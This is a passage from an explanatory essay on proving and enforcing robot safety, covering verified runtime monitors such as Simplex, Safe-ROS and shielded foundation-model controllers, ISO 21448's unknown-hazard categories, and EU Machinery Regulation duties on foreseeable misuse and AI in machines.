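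They also show that if the model is slightly wrong, the system still stays in the safe set as long as the errors are sufficiently small and fade to nothing at the set's edge. A small, persistent disturbance can push the system out, but only into a slightly larger set whose size depends on the disturbance. If uneven floors could take h down to −0.1 m, the designer can add 0.1 m to the required gap. With this margin, the robot is robust in the sense that made safety decidable for noisy physical systems.

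### Letting a small verified part overrule the rest

A robot's navigation software may be a large neural network or a program that engineers revise every week, and a new proof after each change would be impractical. The Simplex design, from the 1990s, avoids the need for one. A monitor checks each command from the unverified software and passes it on if it is known to be safe. Otherwise a fallback, such as emergency braking, takes over. Only the monitor and the fallback need a proof. Rice's theorem for robots does not prevent this, because the monitor checks one command at a time, using a model of the robot's motion.

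Bohrer and colleagues generated a monitor of this kind from their proof and extended its guarantee to the machine code. They tested it on a simulated car on three courses, with several automatic controllers and amateur human drivers. The monitor rejected less than 5% of the commands. A separate check of whether the car's motion matched the model's physics failed between about 4% and 66% of the time, most often in wide curves at almost 30 m/s. When that check fails, the car brakes, but the proof no longer fully covers it. No run produced a safety violation, although safety during those periods was tested rather than proved.

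Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, put a verified stop function on a four-wheeled robot for inspecting nuclear waste stores. The robot plans its route with ordinary, unverified navigation packages. A separate program has one rule, to stop the robot if an obstacle comes within 5 cm. An intermediate program carries out the stop by replacing every speed command with zero. In the laboratory, the robot stopped each time the team moved cones and barrels into its path. In simulation, the stop function stopped the robot so often that the team adjusted the navigation settings.

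The proof is weaker than the tests suggest. It shows that whenever the program believes an obstacle is too close, it will eventually believe that the robot has stopped. "Eventually" has no time limit, because the model checker could not express one, so a robot that stopped after ten minutes would comply. Timing is critical at 5 cm. A robot with the hospital robot's reaction time and brakes could stop within 5 cm of a stationary obstacle only if it was driving at less than about 0.35 m/s. The stop function also shares its laser scanner and computer with the navigation software, which Benjumea and colleagues accept as a compromise for a prototype.

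*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) extends the approach to robots that follow spoken or written instructions. A large foundation model interprets the instruction and the camera images, then passes a short list of numbers between −1 and 1 to a small network with two layers of 32 units. The small network also receives simple safety readings, such as laser distances, and chooses the final action. The safety rules, such as not driving forward when an obstacle is close, must hold for every list of numbers the large model could send. Even if the large model misreads the images, its output therefore cannot make the small network choose a forbidden action in the verified region.

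That region covered between 78.9% and 99.4% of the small network's possible inputs, and the calculations took from 23 seconds to 55 minutes. Outside the region, a shield checks each action while the robot is running and replaces any unsafe one. With the shield on, the simulated robots broke no safety rules. The shield usually reduced performance only slightly, but for a robot with an off-the-shelf foundation model the success rate fell from 80.1% to 68.2%. A real robot made 18 indoor trips with the shield on and had no collisions. With the shield off, it collided in 27.8% of trips, and it reached its goal equally often either way.

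Eighteen trips without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of about 15%, so most of the assurance has to come from the proof. The proof is probabilistic, and for the simulated robots it gives 99.99% confidence that at most 0.5% of the certified region is unsafe. The 0.5% is a share of all possible readings rather than of those a robot meets, so a robot that spent much of its day in the unsafe part would break the rules far more than 0.5% of the time. Corsi and colleagues' bound on the violation rate includes this dependence on where the robot spends its time.

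### When the assumptions fail

If the corridor is wet and the hospital robot can brake at only 2 m/s², it needs 1.2 m and 1.1 seconds to stop. A person can cover 2.2 m in that time, so the safe gap rises from 1.9 m to 3.4 m. If the floor is dry but the person is running at 4 m/s, the safe gap is 3.1 m. The original proof is still correct, but its assumptions don't hold in either case. The robot can test some assumptions itself, for instance by comparing its actual braking with the expected value and driving more slowly if the brakes are weak, but it cannot test how fast the next person will come round the corner.

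The proof also concerns the true gap, while the robot has only a measurement of it. If the scanner's error is never more than 5 cm, adding 5 cm to the required gap solves the problem. No margin helps if the robot fails to detect a person at all. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, imagine a forklift truck whose AI emergency brake never engages because the system does not recognise a colleague stepping out from behind a stack of boxes. A rule based on distance alone is less likely to fail this way, because it makes the truck stop for any solid object, recognised or not. The designer can also allow for the blocked view by having the truck approach every blind corner as if someone were about to step out. But the distance rule would still not stop the truck for a tube lying below the scanner's beam.

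Braking is a good fallback only where standing still is safe. Benjumea and colleagues point out that their robot might stop beside a hazard, and a hospital robot might stop in a doorway during a fire. Moving again can be worse, as when the Cruise car in San Francisco stopped and then drove on with a woman underneath it. A designer therefore has to prove both that the robot will stop and that the place where it stops is safe.

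A robot that never moves satisfies the invariant. In a busy corridor, somebody is nearly always within 1.9 m, so the hospital robot would spend much of its time braking. At 0.5 m/s it would need a gap of only 0.53 m, so it might arrive sooner by driving slowly. To guard against robots that are safe but useless, Bohrer and colleagues also prove that a robot still moving towards its waypoint can always reach it within the speed limits. This proof took 589 human interventions, about twice as many as the safety proof.

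### Unknown hazards in a standard for road vehicles

The car industry has a standard for dangers that arise even when every part works as designed. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), also called ISO 21448, sets as its goal the "absence of unreasonable risk" from such shortcomings. It divides scenarios into four areas, for which the hospital robot can supply examples:

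| | Known to the developers | Unknown to the developers |
|---|---|---|
| **Not hazardous** | Area 1: a parked bed | Area 4: a drifting balloon that the robot would handle well |
| **Hazardous** | Area 2: a wet floor | Area 3: a tube that nobody thought of |

Developers reduce Area 2 by changing the design or restricting its use. They reduce Area 3 by searching for unknown hazards, which moves the ones they find into Area 2. An ISO draft of the standard has separate clauses for deciding whether the remaining risk from known hazardous scenarios is acceptable and for evaluating the unknown ones.

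The standard has a permanent category for unknown hazards, which implies that some will remain when the car goes on sale, so it does not demand complete foresight. Developers cannot list the hazards in Area 3, but they can estimate how often one will occur, for example with the Good–Turing method. A related standard, ISO 34502 (ISO, 2022), has one annex on using random tests to find unknown critical scenarios and another on "positive risk balance", which roughly means causing less harm overall than human drivers do. Waymo's comparison of crash rates addresses whether its cars achieve this.

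The standard's weak point is the word "unreasonable", because people can disagree about how much unknown risk is too much. The standard may also change, since ISO marked it for revision in October 2025.

### Operating conditions

A manufacturer can also reduce the unknowns by declaring operating conditions, which are the places, weather, speeds and tasks it designed the robot for. For the hospital robot, these could be level indoor floors, braking of at least 4 m/s² and people who approach at no more than 2 m/s. These conditions are the assumptions of the proof, written for the robot's users.

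Declared conditions are useful only if somebody enforces them. People run in emergency departments, so the hospital must keep the robot out or the manufacturer must recalculate the gap for runners. Some conditions are easy to build in. For example, the robot can be programmed not to cross a boundary on its map, much as Waymo kept its cars away from roads that might flood. Others need a sensor, such as one that detects when a floor is wet from mopping. If a manufacturer declares that the floor must be dry but supplies neither a sensor nor a procedure for keeping it dry, it has moved the risk onto the hospital without reducing it.

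### Foreseeable misuse in European law

The European Union's Machinery Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2023) will apply to machines such as the hospital robot but not to ordinary motor vehicles. A Northern Ireland Assembly document confirms that it takes effect on 20 January 2027, replacing the Machinery Directive.

The regulation requires the manufacturer to assess the risks of the intended use and of any "reasonably foreseeable misuse". It defines this misuse as use other than that intended in the instructions, but "which may result from readily predictable human behaviour". A visitor letting a child ride on the robot would probably count, and a nurse using it to hold a door open might too. Rebuilding it as a racing cart probably would not.

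For machines that change their own behaviour after sale, the assessment must include hazards from the intended development of that behaviour that are foreseeable when the machine goes on the market. Such a machine must also never act beyond its "defined task and movement space". A monitor can keep a robot within its movement space by checking its position and leaving room to stop, without forecasting what people will do.

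The regulation also requires manufacturers to try first to design a hazard out, then to add protective measures, and finally to warn users about any remaining risk. For the hospital robot, a lower top speed would be a design change, a monitor would be a protective measure, and a notice about wet floors would be a warning. An emergency stop button may back up other safeguards but may not replace them.

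A manufacturer's duties apply only to use under the conditions it foresees and in "foreseeable abnormal situations". This limits even rules that sound absolute, such as the one that errors in the logic of a control system "shall not lead to hazardous situations". Without that limit, the rule could seem to require the manufacturer to rule out every dangerous error in advance. The European Union also accepts that an objective may be unattainable given the state of the art, in which case the manufacturer must come as close to it as possible.

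The rules for AI in machines are still incomplete. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which came into force on 27 July 2026, removed machinery from the products directly subject to the high-risk requirements of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. The European Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own standards for high-risk AI, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act.

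Ståhl and Romani object that this leaves workers' protection uncertain for two years, because standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee. The gap is in the rules specific to AI, since the general duties on control systems will apply from January 2027. But their forklift example, in which nobody can find out why the brake failed, exposes a weakness in those duties. The Machinery Regulation requires certain self-changing machines to record data about safety decisions and keep it for a year, but only so that a national authority can ask for proof that the machine complies. This provision does not give the driver or the safety representative access to the record.

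They also fear that a narrower definition of "safety component" could exclude AI-supported braking. Under the 2026 regulation, a system counts as a safety component if its provider's stated purpose for it is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if it serves only convenience or efficiency. A collision brake clearly qualifies. Navigation software may not, even though its bad forecasts make the brake necessary. This division suits a robot whose verified monitor can override its navigation, but it would be dangerous for a robot that relies on navigation software alone to avoid hitting people.

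Neither ISO 21448 nor the Machinery Regulation requires a robot or its manufacturer to foresee everything, but both call for more than a list of what the designers happened to think of. A tube on a hospital floor is readily predictable even if nobody at the company predicted it, and the undecidability of the halting problem would be no defence. Each published accident also adds to what counts as foreseeable. After the reports on the Cruise crash, a company that builds hospital robots could hardly argue that nobody would have expected a person to end up underneath a robot.
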